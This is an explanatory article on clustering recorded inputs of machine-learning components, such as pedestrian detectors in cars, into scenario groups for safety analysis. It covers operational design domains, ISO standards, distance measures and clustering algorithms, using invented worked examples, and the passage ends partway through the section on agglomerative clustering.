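# Clustering the operational inputs of a machine-learning system into scenario groups for safety analysis

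## What scenario groups are and why safety analysis needs them

A machine-learning component in a safety-critical product, such as the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images, receives far more kinds of input than anyone can test one by one. Safety engineers therefore sort recorded inputs into groups of similar ones and analyse the groups. Given a measure of how far apart any two recordings are, a clustering algorithm does this sorting automatically by putting close ones together. A scenario group is a group of this kind that engineers treat as a unit of safety analysis. Engineers look for groups in which the component fails, use the list of groups to argue that their data cover every kind of situation, and decide how many tests to run on each group.

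### The basic terms

A pedestrian detector receives one camera image at a time and returns a box around each person in it. Its *operational input space* is every image the camera could deliver in the conditions the maker intends the car for. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example published by the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) splits the definition of an input space into a semantic part, which describes the surroundings (roads, weather and light), and a syntactic part, which describes the data, such as the size and resolution of the images. Both parts matter for grouping because a new camera changes every input even if the streets stay the same.

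The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated conditions under which the system has to work. The detector's ODD might cover city and country roads, day and night, dry or rainy weather, and speeds up to 60 km/h, but exclude snow. The standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) also includes conditions of the automated system itself, such as vehicle speed. The term began with cars and has since spread to aviation. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) distinguishes an ODD's parameters and their ranges from the relations between the parameters, such as how a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed. Experts can often write down the ranges, but the relations are much harder to define, and Christensen and colleagues consider those that depend on something like weather almost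 impossible to define beforehand.

A *scenario* is a stretch of operation, described by its surroundings, its participants and what they do. ISO distinguishes it from a scene, which is a snapshot. A child stepping off the kerb between parked cars is a scenario, and one instant of it is a scene. For a component that handles single images, one scene is the whole scenario. A clustering algorithm, however, works only on the sensor's record of a scene, not on the scene itself. The same street corner photographed through a clean lens and a wet one can produce very different images, while two different corners in the dark may produce nearly the same image.

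A *failure* is an output that breaks the component's requirement, so someone has to write the requirement first. In Hawkins's example, a stop-sign detector must find the sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the planned path. Missing the sign in one frame is not a hazard there, because the same sign appears in many frames. For the pedestrian detector, a failure here means any image in which it misses a person close enough to matter for braking. This can happen even when nothing in the car is broken. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, and ISO uses the term *triggering condition* for the specific condition in a scenario that sets off a component's weakness.

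The last term is the *operational profile*, the probability that each input or scenario group occurs in real use. A failure rate for the whole component is meaningful only for a given operational profile.

### How an average hides the worst group

Suppose the detector's operation falls into three scenario groups, with these invented figures:

| Scenario group | Share of operation | Failure rate in the group | Failures per million images | Share of all failures |
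|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 23.7% |
| Dry night | 9% | 1% | 900 | 23.7% |
| Rainy night | 1% | 20% | 2,000 | 52.6% |

The overall failure rate is the sum of the groups' rates, each multiplied by the group's share of operation:

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.0038

The detector's overall miss rate is 0.38%, or about one image in 263. It misses one time in five on rainy nights, so this seemingly tolerable rate describes its behaviour then very badly. Rainy nights are the rarest group, yet they account for about 53% of the failures.

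Engineers can use the same numbers to decide which failures to work on first. Removing every daylight failure would lower the overall rate to 0.29%. Halving the failure rate on rainy nights would lower it to 0.28%, even though only one image in a hundred shows a rainy night. Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem on rainy nights, because a random sample of 100 operational images has about a 37% chance of including none.

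The overall rate also changes with the mix of conditions, even if the detector stays the same. If rainy nights rise to 5% of operation in a wet autumn and daylight falls to 86%, the overall rate rises to about 1.2%. Engineers who know the three separate rates can recalculate the overall rate for any season or city, instead of testing again as they would have to if they knew only the average.

The choice of groups affects which problems the analysis reveals. If the engineers had split operation only into day and night, night would have 10% of the images and a failure rate of 2.9%. The overall failure rate would still be 0.38%, and every figure would be correct, but a severe problem with rain would look like a moderate problem with darkness. Someone might then order more street-lit training images and not address the rain.

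Finer groups also have a drawback, because each one contains less data. Experts traditionally make groups by hand, listing the conditions that matter and crossing them. Hawkins's list has six features (rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs) with three or four levels each, giving 1,728 combinations. One of the example's data requirements is to have samples of every viable combination. Its data set has roughly 52,000 images, so an even spread would put about 30 in each combination, and real driving conditions are not evenly distributed. Hawkins's data is also short of heavy rain, and the remedy is to add synthetic images. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, likewise build scenario families by hand, crossing ODD conditions with a catalogue of 21 driving behaviours such as lane changes and unprotected left turns. Everyone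 knows what such groups mean, but they contain only distinctions that an expert thought of, and clustering might find others.

### A clustering is not yet a partition

The table above relies on a *partition*, a division of the whole input space that puts every possible image in exactly one group. A clustering algorithm labels only a finite set of recordings. Those labels don't determine which groups the images that matter for safety, the ones the car has yet to record, belong to.

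Engineers need an *assignment rule* to place each new input in a scenario group or declare that it fits none. The recordings do not determine this rule. Suppose an algorithm clusters images by brightness alone, on a scale from 0 to 100. The night images lie between 5 and 15 with an average of 10, and the daylight images lie between 60 and 90 with an average of 75. Nobody recorded anything at dusk. Then a new image arrives with a brightness of 40, between the two clusters.

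- A rule that picks the nearest cluster average puts it with the night images, at a distance of 30 against 35.
- A rule that picks the nearest recorded image puts it with the daylight images, at a distance of 20 against 25.
- A rule that rejects anything more than 15 away from every recorded image declares that it fits neither.

All three rules agree on every image in the recordings, so no check on those recordings can distinguish them. But if the detector is poor at dusk, the first rule raises the failure rate for night, the second raises the rate for daylight, and the third puts the failures among the leftover images. The third is probably the least misleading, provided the engineers remember the leftovers. For the groups to form a partition, the leftovers must also count as a group, with their own share of operation and their own failure rate.

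Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, work on a close relative of this problem: given recorded operating conditions, decide whether a new condition lies inside the ODD. They place a bell-shaped function on each recorded condition, worth 1 at that point and falling towards 0 with distance. If αᵢ is the value that the i-th function gives for a new condition, the combined score is

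α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_N)

so that two recorded conditions which each give 0.5 together give 0.75. The new condition counts as inside if the score reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold with recordings they had held back and a documented limit on how often the rule may shut out valid conditions. Samples known to lie outside must score below a second, lower limit, and where one scores too high the method narrows the functions responsible. The outcome is a single in-or-out decision, so this is no clustering, but it gives a fair idea of how many choices go into extending a finite sample to a whole space. They also warn against the obvious shortcut of drawing a convex envelope around the data, which may enclose regions that do not belong to the ODD at all.

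Driving research takes the idea of treating scenario groups as partitions from software testing, where testers divide the possible inputs into blocks and try a few from each. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) use scenario types such as "free drive", "lane change" and "cut-in" as the blocks, which either experts or a clustering algorithm can supply. Either way, they assume that the driving data are diverse enough, and they note that most data-driven work makes this assumption without stating it. Good clustering results don't show that the assumption holds, because a thousand hours of driving on one straight stretch of motorway would also cluster well.

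### Three uses with different requirements

Engineers use scenario groups to find where the component fails, to claim that they have seen every kind of scenario, and to allocate tests. Published work and safety arguments tend to shift between these purposes, but a group that is good for one can be useless for another.

Someone searching for failures wants the failures in a group to share a cause, because one repair then fixes them all. "Rainy night" may not be such a group. Perhaps half of its failures come from headlamps reflected in wet asphalt, which more training images might fix, and the rest come from drops on the lens, which call for a better lens cover. Drops on the lens will also spoil some daylight images, so failures with the same cause end up in different groups in the table. Hauer and colleagues similarly distinguish blocks meant to expose defects, which should follow a hypothesis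 about defects (for instance, that certain weather degrades a sensor), from blocks meant to check requirements, which should follow what the system has to do.

Causes of failure are also specific to one version of one system. Hauer and colleagues describe a car that changes lanes into a gap and comes too close to a neighbouring car. The next software version keeps a larger distance, judges the gap too small and stays in its lane, so the recorded situation in which the first version failed no longer contains a lane change. Engineers must expect failure groups to go out of date with every retraining.

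A *coverage claim* is the statement that the data or the tests include every scenario group, or every group above a stated probability. It requires groups that a person can describe, find in the ODD and recognise in a new recording. The list must include even the kinds of scenario that the component handles perfectly. Automatic clusters are least suited to this use. Hauer and colleagues point out that, depending on the distance measure, clusters need not match the scenario types that a person would pick out. For example, a cluster may reflect a real pattern in the data, such as "bluish, slightly blurred, bright patch at lower left", that no ODD mentions.

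"Every kind" is also hard to define, because one can always invent another scenario type. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a kangaroo, a new object that can be enough on its own to challenge a driving system. A coverage claim therefore has meaning only relative to a chosen partition, and a coarser partition makes the claim easier to meet. If the only group is "driving", a single image completes the coverage. Hauer and colleagues offer a statistical test of whether a list of types is complete, but it takes the types as given.

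For allocating tests, what counts is that the inputs in a group have a similar probability of failure, so that a few of them can stand for the rest. Imagine that the 20% on rainy nights is really a mixture, with 39% on unlit roads and 1% on lit ones, in equal parts. A test team that happens to record on lit roads will report 1% for the whole group. It would do better to split the group, even if the ODD has no entry for street lighting. In the other direction, daylight in the city and daylight in the country might both fail at 0.1%. The test planner can merge them without loss, whereas anyone making a coverage claim has to keep them apart. (If the groups have nothing to do with where failures lie, it is not even clear that testing by groups beats drawing tests at random.)

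In this literature, "allocation" can also mean assigning tests to test environments, such as a simulator or a physical rig. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in this sense. In its case study of a reversing truck, tests with a low sun near the edge of the camera's view go to a scale truck with real hardware, because the simulator does not reproduce glare reliably. These tests form a sensible group, based on a limitation of the simulator.

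One clustering might satisfy all three requirements, but there is no reason to expect it to. In Hawkins's example, the data set has too few images of several wildlife warning signs, so the developers pool them into one class, which balances the data. But if the finished detector misses only one of those signs, the pooled class will dilute the failures, much as the "night" group diluted the failures in rain.

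The most tempting mistake is to cluster recordings, find that most failures fall in a few clusters, fix those failures, and then present the same clusters as evidence that the data cover the operational design domain (ODD). The clusters are derived from the recordings, so they can't reveal that a kind of scenario was never recorded.

### The demands of the standards

Three relevant ISO documents for road vehicles call for manufacturers to account for the operating domain. None of their clause or annex titles mentions clustering, and ISO's descriptions of the documents leave manufacturers wide freedom in choosing a method.

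The oldest is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), which ISO describes as a general argument framework with guidance on measures. It has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios, and each includes an evaluation of the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios. Its examples of suitable measures include test cases "with a high coverage of relevant scenarios". Whether coverage is high depends on how someone has divided the scenarios.

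ISO 34502 (*Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, 2022) comes closest to requiring scenario groups. One of its main tasks is to derive a representative set of test scenarios to argue "a sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario ...". However, ISO marks the annex on segmenting the test space as informative, so it is not binding. Even a binding requirement allows exceptions if the manufacturer justifies them. The framework covers only limited-access highways, so it does not apply to a pedestrian detector for city streets.

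ISO 34502 also separates two of the uses above. Its analysis starts from the scenarios and deliberately leaves weaknesses of a particular implementation to a separate analysis of the system. The standard's example of such a weakness is the limits of a machine-learning algorithm in classifying an object. This separation lets different manufacturers, or a regulator, reuse one set of scenarios, but the set contains no information about where a given detector fails.

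The third document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, addresses machine learning directly. Its introduction states that the range of applications and the speed of change rule out detailed requirements on process or product, so it relies instead on each project's own assurance argument. It still sets some firm requirements, many of which Hawkins restates. Developers must report when the component meets its safety requirements in only part of the input space, and they must record known weaknesses together with the subdomains where these occur, which in effect requires them to record failure groups. Test cases must adequately verify the safety requirements within the specified input space. To derive these cases, developers choose an appropriate combination of methods from a list that includes equivalence classes, which are sets of inputs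 that a program should treat alike. The document does not specify how to find such classes among millions of camera images.

Researchers have not closed the gap either. Skoglund and colleagues say it is still a challenge to determine whether a test suite sufficiently covers an ODD, and Shinde and colleagues, writing in August 2026, call coverage adequacy an active research area. ISO lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. On 7 October 2026, it also registered a project for the first part, on definitions and concepts, of a new series called *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*.

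## Choosing the features and the distance

Since the standards leave the method open, engineers who cluster recordings must choose the distance themselves. They calculate it from *features*, the measurements or tags that represent a recording. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) repeats a definition from earlier work, in which a scenario distance measures how much two scenarios differ in a selection of features and is zero if those features are identical. An algorithm therefore cannot separate two recordings that agree on every selected feature, even if they differ in other ways.

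In four example scenes, a pedestrian is ahead of the car. Time to collision is the time the car would take to reach the pedestrian at its current speed.

| Scene | Weather | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rain | 1.2 s |
| B | Rain | 7.8 s |
| C | Dry | 1.3 s |
| D | Dry | 8.0 s |

Grouping by weather puts A with B and C with D, while grouping by time to collision puts A with C and B with D. If drops on the lens make the pedestrian detector miss the person in A and B, grouping by weather gives one group with a failure rate of 100% and one with 0%. Grouping by time to collision gives two groups at 50%, so neither group isolates the failures. The result is reversed if the engineers are testing braking software that reacts too late whenever less than two seconds remain. The software fails in A and C, so grouping by time to collision isolates the failures and grouping by weather gives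 two groups at 50%.

Choosing a distance means assuming what failures depend on, usually before seeing any failures. Using both features doesn't remove this assumption. Each of the four scenes would then be its own group, and a third feature would split larger data sets further, so someone eventually has to decide which differences to ignore.

Ries (2024) makes the same point with three street scenes in *Fahrsequenz-Clustering zur datenbasierten Szenarienanalyse für die Validierung urbaner automatisierter Fahrfunktionen*, a doctoral thesis on clustering stretches of city driving. A developer of emergency braking for pedestrians would call two of the scenes similar because both contain a pedestrian, but a developer working on detecting crossing traffic would disagree. Ries concludes that no distance can be valid for everyone, and that earlier clustering work avoided the problem by narrowing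 the scenarios, for example to motorways or to a single other road user. His own method groups sequences only within one stretch of road, and only if the participants behave in the same way, which still requires a definition of "the same".

### Four kinds of description

| Description | Captures | Misses | Main cost | Can a reviewer read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tags and parameters (speed, gap, lighting) | Conditions that someone listed | Conditions that nobody listed | Labelling, extra sensors | Yes |
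| Trajectories of road users | How a situation develops | Light, weather, the look of the image | Tracking every road user | Yes, as a drawing, if there are few vehicles |
| Embedding from a general image network | Overall appearance, including patterns without a name | Speeds, and often small or distant objects | Low, because the network already exists | Only through example images |
| Signals inside the tested component | Differences that change the component's processing | Differences that the component ignores | Access to the model, and recalculation after retraining | Hardly |

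**Tags and parameters** capture only what someone chose to list. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes a traffic scene as a graph, with road users as nodes and relations such as "following" or "oncoming" as links. It then searches the graph for 18 patterns defined by hand. Across real and simulated traffic, these patterns covered 62% of the road users, and the other 38% fit no pattern on the list.

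Engineers can also combine tags with other features. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) sorts crash records into 20 clusters, using 14 scenario templates and a six-number embedding of each crash's written narrative. The paper reports that the embeddings separated crashes that had the same template but different circumstances. They also separated records whose text contained nothing relevant to the incident, which helps with cleaning the data, but those records are not really a scenario group.

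**Trajectories** also capture how events unfold. They are commonly compared with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time until two paths match as well as possible, so a slow and a fast lane change count as the same manoeuvre. This is useful for cataloguing manoeuvres, but it can hide the difference in speed that makes one of them dangerous. The source of the recordings also matters. Ries points out that a car's own sensors lose road users behind other vehicles and vegetation, whereas cameras on drones or masts follow nearly everyone. But a drone's recording contains no image from the car's camera, so it can't show on its own why a pedestrian detector failed.

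**Embeddings from a general image network** don't require a list of conditions. Engineers run each image through a network already trained on a large collection of photographs and keep the numbers from one of its late layers. Images that look similar tend to have embeddings that are close together. For a pedestrian detector, the weakness is that these embeddings can miss small but important objects. A child 60 metres away fills a tiny part of the picture, so an embedding of the whole picture may barely change if the child disappears.

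A related approach computes one embedding for a whole driving clip. *AXE* (2026), a technical report from a driving challenge, does this because rule-based classes such as "straight driving" cannot distinguish the clips within a class. The team looks for new training clips near earlier failures. To check the distance, they compared one scene with its five nearest neighbours (at distances of about 0.08 to 0.12), random scenes (0.36 to 1.01) and the five farthest scenes (above 1.8). The nearest scenes resembled it in the curve of the car's path, the road layout and the density of objects. This visual check of a few examples does not establish that the distance also reflects rain or glare.

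**Signals inside the component** are the features closest to the failure. If the detector is a neural network, engineers can compare images by the network's intermediate values, or by maps of which neurons mattered for an output. But a missed pedestrian may leave almost no trace in the later layers, and clustering can then put her image in a harmless-looking group with images of empty dark streets. This makes the signals risky for finding what a detector overlooks, although they are good for finding what confuses it.

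Christensen and colleagues compare ODDs by output alone. They call two ODDs similar if the functions attached to them produce the same set of outputs, apart from negligible exceptions. In their example, one ODD has two non-negative parameters that add up to at most 2, and its function returns the sum. The other has a single parameter between 0 and 2, and its function returns it unchanged. Both functions produce every value from 0 to 2, so the ODDs count as similar. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the definition leaves out what the conditions mean, how often each output occurs and how much it matters for safety.

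### Random-forest proximity

Kruber, Wurst and Botsch (2020), in *An Unsupervised Random Forest Clustering Technique for Automatic Traffic Scenario Categorization*, start from parameters that experts chose, but calculate the distance between scenarios from the structure of the data. They ran the traffic simulator SUMO on eight road layouts from Ingolstadt and the A9 motorway, with merges, crossings and roundabouts. SUMO's simulated drivers normally avoid accidents, so the researchers altered reaction times and right-of-way rules to cause collisions and near misses. They kept 22,519 two-second scenarios from 2.2 million simulated seconds. In each scenario, two vehicles were about to collide within 0.3 seconds, or to pass within 0.3 metres of each other while still moving.

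Ten features describe each scenario: each vehicle's speed at the start and end, whether each one braked, the angle between them, the radius of the road, the speed limit and the number of lanes.

A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions such as "is the speed limit above 60?" The end point a case reaches in a tree is called a leaf. Forests normally learn from labelled examples, but Kruber and colleagues have no labels, so they proceed as follows.

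1. They treat the real scenarios as one class and evenly scattered artificial points as the other. A tree can tell the two classes apart only by finding the regions where real scenarios crowd together.
2. They grow each tree on a random sample of the scenarios. At every branch they draw about √10 of the ten features at random, and choose the question that best separates real from artificial points.
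3. They stop splitting a branch once its mixture of real and artificial points is pure enough. A threshold, i_min, sets how pure.
4. For each pair of scenarios i and j, they count the trees in which both end in the same leaf and divide by the number of trees. This gives the proximity P_ij, between 0 and 1.
5. They convert the proximity into a distance, D_ij = √(1 − P_ij).

If two scenarios share a leaf in 150 of the 200 trees, their proximity is 0.75 and their distance is 0.5.

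The researchers don't generate the artificial points, but assume that every branch holds as many of them as real ones, spread evenly between the lowest and highest value of each feature. Say a branch holds 100 real scenarios with speeds from 0 to 100 km/h, 80 of them below 50. The question "below 50?" puts 80 real and 50 artificial points in one group and 20 real and 50 artificial points in the other, so it partly separates the two classes. If the real speeds were evenly spread, the question wouldn't separate them at all. Not having to generate the points matters when there are many features, because filling the space would take a huge number of them.

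Hierarchical clustering then merges the closest groups step by step, which puts similar scenarios next to each other. Kruber and colleagues drew the proximities as a coloured square and looked for bright blocks along the diagonal. Motorway scenarios separated clearly from most city scenarios. They then reclustered the 9,876 scenarios in the city-traffic block, found one dominant cluster of 7,427, and clustered that a third time. Three of the resulting groups were side crashes: at a crossing with the car going roughly straight, at a crossing with the car turning, and at the entry to a roundabout.

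The separation of motorway and city is weak evidence for the method, because the researchers had picked road features that ought to separate these settings and said beforehand that the big clusters should come from those features. The three side-crash groups are more interesting, because the distance separated scenarios that a test designer would rather keep together. Kruber and colleagues remark that a test designer could merge these groups, since tests on one crossing with varied trajectories would supply data for all three.

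Higher values of the threshold i_min generally give larger blocks, and the best value depends on the data. The method is also computationally demanding because it needs a proximity for every pair of scenarios. The table has about 507 million entries for 22,519 scenarios and would have a trillion for a million scenarios.

The features are also still weighted, because including several versions of one quantity raises its influence even if nobody sets a weight. Six of the ten features describe speed or a change in speed. If the forest draws three features at a branch, about 97% of the draws include at least one of those six, but only 71% include at least one of the three road features. A weather feature, had the simulator supplied one, would have appeared in 30%.

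### Comparing the traffic around the car

Kerber, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering of the Scenario Space for the Assessment of Automated Driving*, object that hand-picked features such as Kruber's capture poorly how a scenario develops and cannot guarantee that they describe it completely. They instead compare the surrounding traffic moment by moment. Their data come from highD, a set of drone recordings of 110,516 vehicles on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the car under study and extracted 46,681 scenarios, each with at least one lane change.

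One method divides the road around the car into eight slots: ahead and behind in its own lane, and ahead, beside and behind in each neighbouring lane. The slots reach 100 metres forwards and 50 metres backwards, and each holds only the nearest vehicle. To compare two scenes, the method overlays them and scores each slot.

- If both scenes have a vehicle in the slot, the score is the distance along the road between the two vehicles, divided by 95 metres, the length of the longest slot.
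- If neither scene has one, the score is 0.
- If only one scene has a vehicle there, the score is 1.5.

The sum over the slots lies between 0 and 12. Suppose the vehicle ahead is 40 metres away in one scene and 59 metres away in the other. This difference adds 19/95 = 0.2 to the sum. If only one of the scenes also has a vehicle ahead in the left lane, that adds 1.5, for a total of 1.7. To compare whole scenarios, Kerber and colleagues compare five scenes per second and average the results.

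The penalty of 1.5 reflects a judgement that a missing vehicle changes a scenario's structure more than any shift in position. That is reasonable, but it makes the distance jump oddly at the edge of the slots. Vehicles at 97 and 99 metres differ by 0.02. At 99 and 101 metres, the second vehicle falls outside its slot, so the same two-metre difference scores 1.5.

A more serious limitation, which Kerber and colleagues acknowledge, is that their distance measure ignores the movement of the car under study. If all traffic drives at 80 km/h in one scenario and 130 km/h in another, with the same gaps between vehicles, the distance between the scenarios is zero. Yet the faster car needs about 2.6 times as far to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Kruber's features would separate these two scenarios, but they contain only the speeds at the start and end of a two-second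 window and nothing about a third vehicle.

Expert rules also apply before any distance is computed. Kerber and colleagues compare only scenarios from the same location with the same number of vehicles, and the clusters they show come from scenarios with three vehicles on a two-lane road. In one cluster, the car follows another vehicle in the left lane. That vehicle then moves into the right lane, ahead of a slower one, to let the car pass.

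The plots of this cluster look alike, but they are poor evidence that the distance is right, because the researchers had lowered the clustering threshold step by step until such plots looked homogeneous. They had no labelled groups for comparison and considered it impossible to benchmark against earlier methods. With five vehicles instead of three, the average distance between scenarios rose from 3.49 to 4.68, and the average cluster shrank from 1.89% of the scenarios to 0.72%, which means about 139 clusters instead of 53. Distances in many dimensions bring further problems, which belong in the discussion of sensor data.

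### Experts' categories or learned features

People who favor expert-defined categories cite readability first. Mühlenstädt and Bause used their 18 patterns to compare 17,000 real scenes from the Argoverse data set with 2,050 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. One pattern, in which a vehicle ahead leaves its lane at a junction, appears in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. A test engineer can act on that finding immediately. Such a pattern also keeps its meaning when the data set grows, and a safety requirement can refer to it by name. Groups from unsupervised learning lack these qualities at first. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that someone has to do extra work to give each group a meaning before judging its relevance to safety.

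One argument for learned features is that expert lists have gaps. Ries gives the example of drivers making way for an emergency vehicle with flashing lights. On a German motorway they have to clear a lane, but in a city they improvise and may drive onto the pavement, which a list of standard manoeuvres doesn't cover. Even a foreseen manoeuvre needs arbitrary limits. "Following" means that two cars have nearly equal speeds, so someone must decide how much difference to allow, and a tolerance tuned on one set of recordings may not suit the next. Ries also reports Hauer and colleagues' argument that every prior human assumption, such as a list of relevant manoeuvres, is a possible source of error.

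Categories can also be too coarse. *Unsupervised and Supervised Learning with the Random Forest Algorithm* (2020), a follow-up to Kruber's work, shows two motorway scenarios of the same type, in which one car approaches another. In one scenario, the approaching car cannot change lanes safely because of other vehicles. For reasons like this, *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graph* (2025) keeps as much of each scenario as possible, including the relations between road users, and learns from the data which features matter.

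Experts can fairly answer the criticism that their lists miss unlisted cases by including a "none of these" category. In Mühlenstädt and Bause's work, 38% of nodes fit none of the patterns, which is a clear warning that the patterns are incomplete. That category doesn't sort the leftover nodes into groups, but clustering could help do so.

They can also reply that learned features contain assumptions, in places where a reviewer is less likely to look. Besides their patterns, Mühlenstädt and Bause trained a network to turn each traffic graph into an embedding of 192 numbers. They made two altered copies of every graph by adding small random errors to speeds and distances and deleting each link with a probability of 10%. The network was trained to place copies of the same graph close together and copies of different graphs apart. This training builds in the assumption that a small change in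 speed or a lost link between two road users does not matter. The network's input includes the type and speed of each road user but no weather, so it cannot learn to separate a wet road from a dry one. The evidence for the embedding is mainly plots and displayed pairs of neighbours. Hauer and colleagues' method also contains assumptions, since it divides the car's surroundings into areas before comparing trajectories.

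Engineers can make a cluster built from learned features readable by inspecting it, naming it and writing a rule for it, provided the name captures why its members are close. Someone who views twenty images from a cluster may call it "rainy junctions" when the images were grouped because one camera produces a slightly bluish picture.

Wurst, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-LaSTS*, use expert knowledge to specify what a learned embedding of traffic scenarios should achieve, and design the network and its training objective accordingly. An automatic procedure finds suitable training examples, so nobody has to label scenarios by hand. They report that their method clusters scenarios and detects new scenario types better than the methods they compared it with. A reviewer can examine the stated aims, though not the individual numbers in the embedding.

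Expert categories suit a coverage claim better, since people have to recognise the groups. The case for them is weaker in a search for failures, because a failure that no category describes could stay in the product, while a meaningless cluster wastes only an hour of an engineer's time looking at images.

### Units, scales and weights

Even after engineers have chosen the features, the units can change the result. Suppose they describe a scene with a pedestrian by the car's speed and the gap to the pedestrian, and use straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) to compare scenes. A new scene X has two recorded neighbours.

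| Scene | Speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50 km/h | 20 m |
| P | 58 km/h | 21 m |
| Q | 51 km/h | 26 m |

With speed in km/h, the distance from X to P is √(8² + 1²) = 8.1 and the distance from X to Q is √(1² + 6²) = 6.1, so Q is the nearest neighbour. In metres per second, the speed differences shrink to 2.2 and 0.28. The distances are then 2.4 to P and 6.0 to Q, so P is the nearest neighbour. If the detector failed in P and worked in Q, the choice of unit determines whether X is grouped with a failure or a success. X is closer to P than to Q in time to collision (1.44 s for X, 1.30 s for P and 1.84 s for Q), but neither unit was chosen for that reason.

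The usual remedy is to put every feature on a common scale, for instance by dividing it by its range in the data. If the recorded speeds span 60 km/h and the gaps span 40 metres, the distances from X are 0.136 to P and 0.151 to Q, whatever the units. But if one new recording has a very long gap, so that the gaps span 200 metres, the distances become 0.133 and 0.034, and Q is nearer again. One outlier, perhaps a sensor error, has changed how unrelated scenes are grouped. Dividing by the standard deviation instead reduces this effect but does not remove it.

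Tags need a scale as well. If engineers code rain as (1, 0) and dry weather as (0, 1), any rainy scene is at least √2, or about 1.41, away from any dry one. A speed scaled from 0 to 1 can differ by at most 1, so weather outweighs speed without anyone having decided that it should. The random-forest proximity avoids the problem of units because its trees only test which side of a limit a value falls on. Kerber's distance has explicit weights, which a reviewer can see and dispute. For example, the penalty for one missing vehicle equals a shift in position of 142.5 metres, which is more than any slot allows.

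Christensen and colleagues treat units more carefully than most. Their score places a bell-shaped function on each recorded condition, and the function's width determines how far away a new condition can be and still count as familiar. A fixed width would make the score depend on the choice of units, so they first scale each parameter, then find the distance from every recording to its nearest neighbour and use the median of these distances as the reference distance. Functions on recordings in dense regions are wide, up to √(ln N) times the reference distance for N recordings, and those on isolated recordings are narrow. Christensen and colleagues prove that the result doesn't depend on the units, as long as the limits used for scaling are converted along with the data.

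On one simple two-dimensional test with parameters already scaled, fixed widths ranked conditions from familiar to unfamiliar about as well as calibrated widths did, but they placed the ODD boundary badly. The area shared by the estimated and true ODD regions was 19% to 29% of their combined area with fixed widths, against 86% to 90% with calibrated ones. A good ranking therefore does not show that the boundary is well placed. Calibration was not sufficient in five dimensions with sparse data, where the default setting reached at most 3% overlap and a narrower setting reached up to 59%.

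The method also has limits that scaling cannot fix. Christensen and colleagues applied it to two aircraft collision-avoidance systems with 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states. Nearly everything it accepted was valid, but it recognised only 59% and 46% of the valid test conditions, respectively, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the known ODD. If someone has recorded an unsafe condition as valid, the method also keeps that condition inside the boundary. Christensen and colleagues therefore offer the method as support for experts, especially in fields where expert knowledge is limited, and rely on a separate safety analysis to show that the system is safe within the boundary.

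## Choosing the algorithm and the number of groups

Different algorithms sort the same recordings into different groups, even when the features and the distance are fixed. Eight invented scenes illustrate this. Each has two features on a common scale, brightness (from 0 at night to 6 in full daylight) and rain (from 0 to 3).

| Scene | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
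| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Rain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Scenes A to G are dry and go from night to day in equal steps. Scene H is a cloudburst in daylight. Suppose the pedestrian detector works in every dry scene and misses a pedestrian in H.

### K-means

K-means represents each group by a centre. The user chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm then works as follows.

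1. Pick k starting centres, often at random.
2. Assign every input to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the inputs assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no input changes group.

The aim of k-means is to minimise the sum of squared distances from the inputs to the centres of their groups. Finding the best solution is computationally hard in general, and the standard algorithm usually stops at a solution that its own steps cannot improve (Schubert, 2022, *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*).

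With k = 2 and starting centres at A and H, k-means puts A to D in one group and E to H in the other, with a sum of 14.5. With starting centres at A and F, it stops at A to C and D to H, with a sum of 16. Engineers therefore run it from many starting points and keep the grouping with the lowest sum. Separating the dry scenes from the rain, as a person might want, gives a sum of 28. K-means splits the dry scenes in half instead, because it tends to produce compact, roundish groups and the dry scenes form a long line.

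H ends up among the bright scenes, which now have a failure rate of 25%. Adding a third group would isolate H here, but only because the data set is so small. With a hundred images of each dry scene and still one of H, isolating H would give a sum of 700, while splitting the dry scenes into three groups and keeping H with the brightest would give about 309. K-means places its centres where most of the data are, so a rare scene gets its own group only if it lies very far from the others or the user asks for very many groups.

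### Agglomerative clustering

Agglomerative clustering, which Kruber and colleagues used, starts with every input in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one remains. The merges form a tree of nested groups, which the user cuts at a chosen distance or number of groups. The user must also choose a *linkage*, the rule for measuring the distance between two groups. Single linkage uses the distance between their closest members, so it can find long or curved groups. Complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest members. Ward's linkage merges the two groups whose union adds least to the k-means sum, so it tends to find the same compact shapes as k-means.

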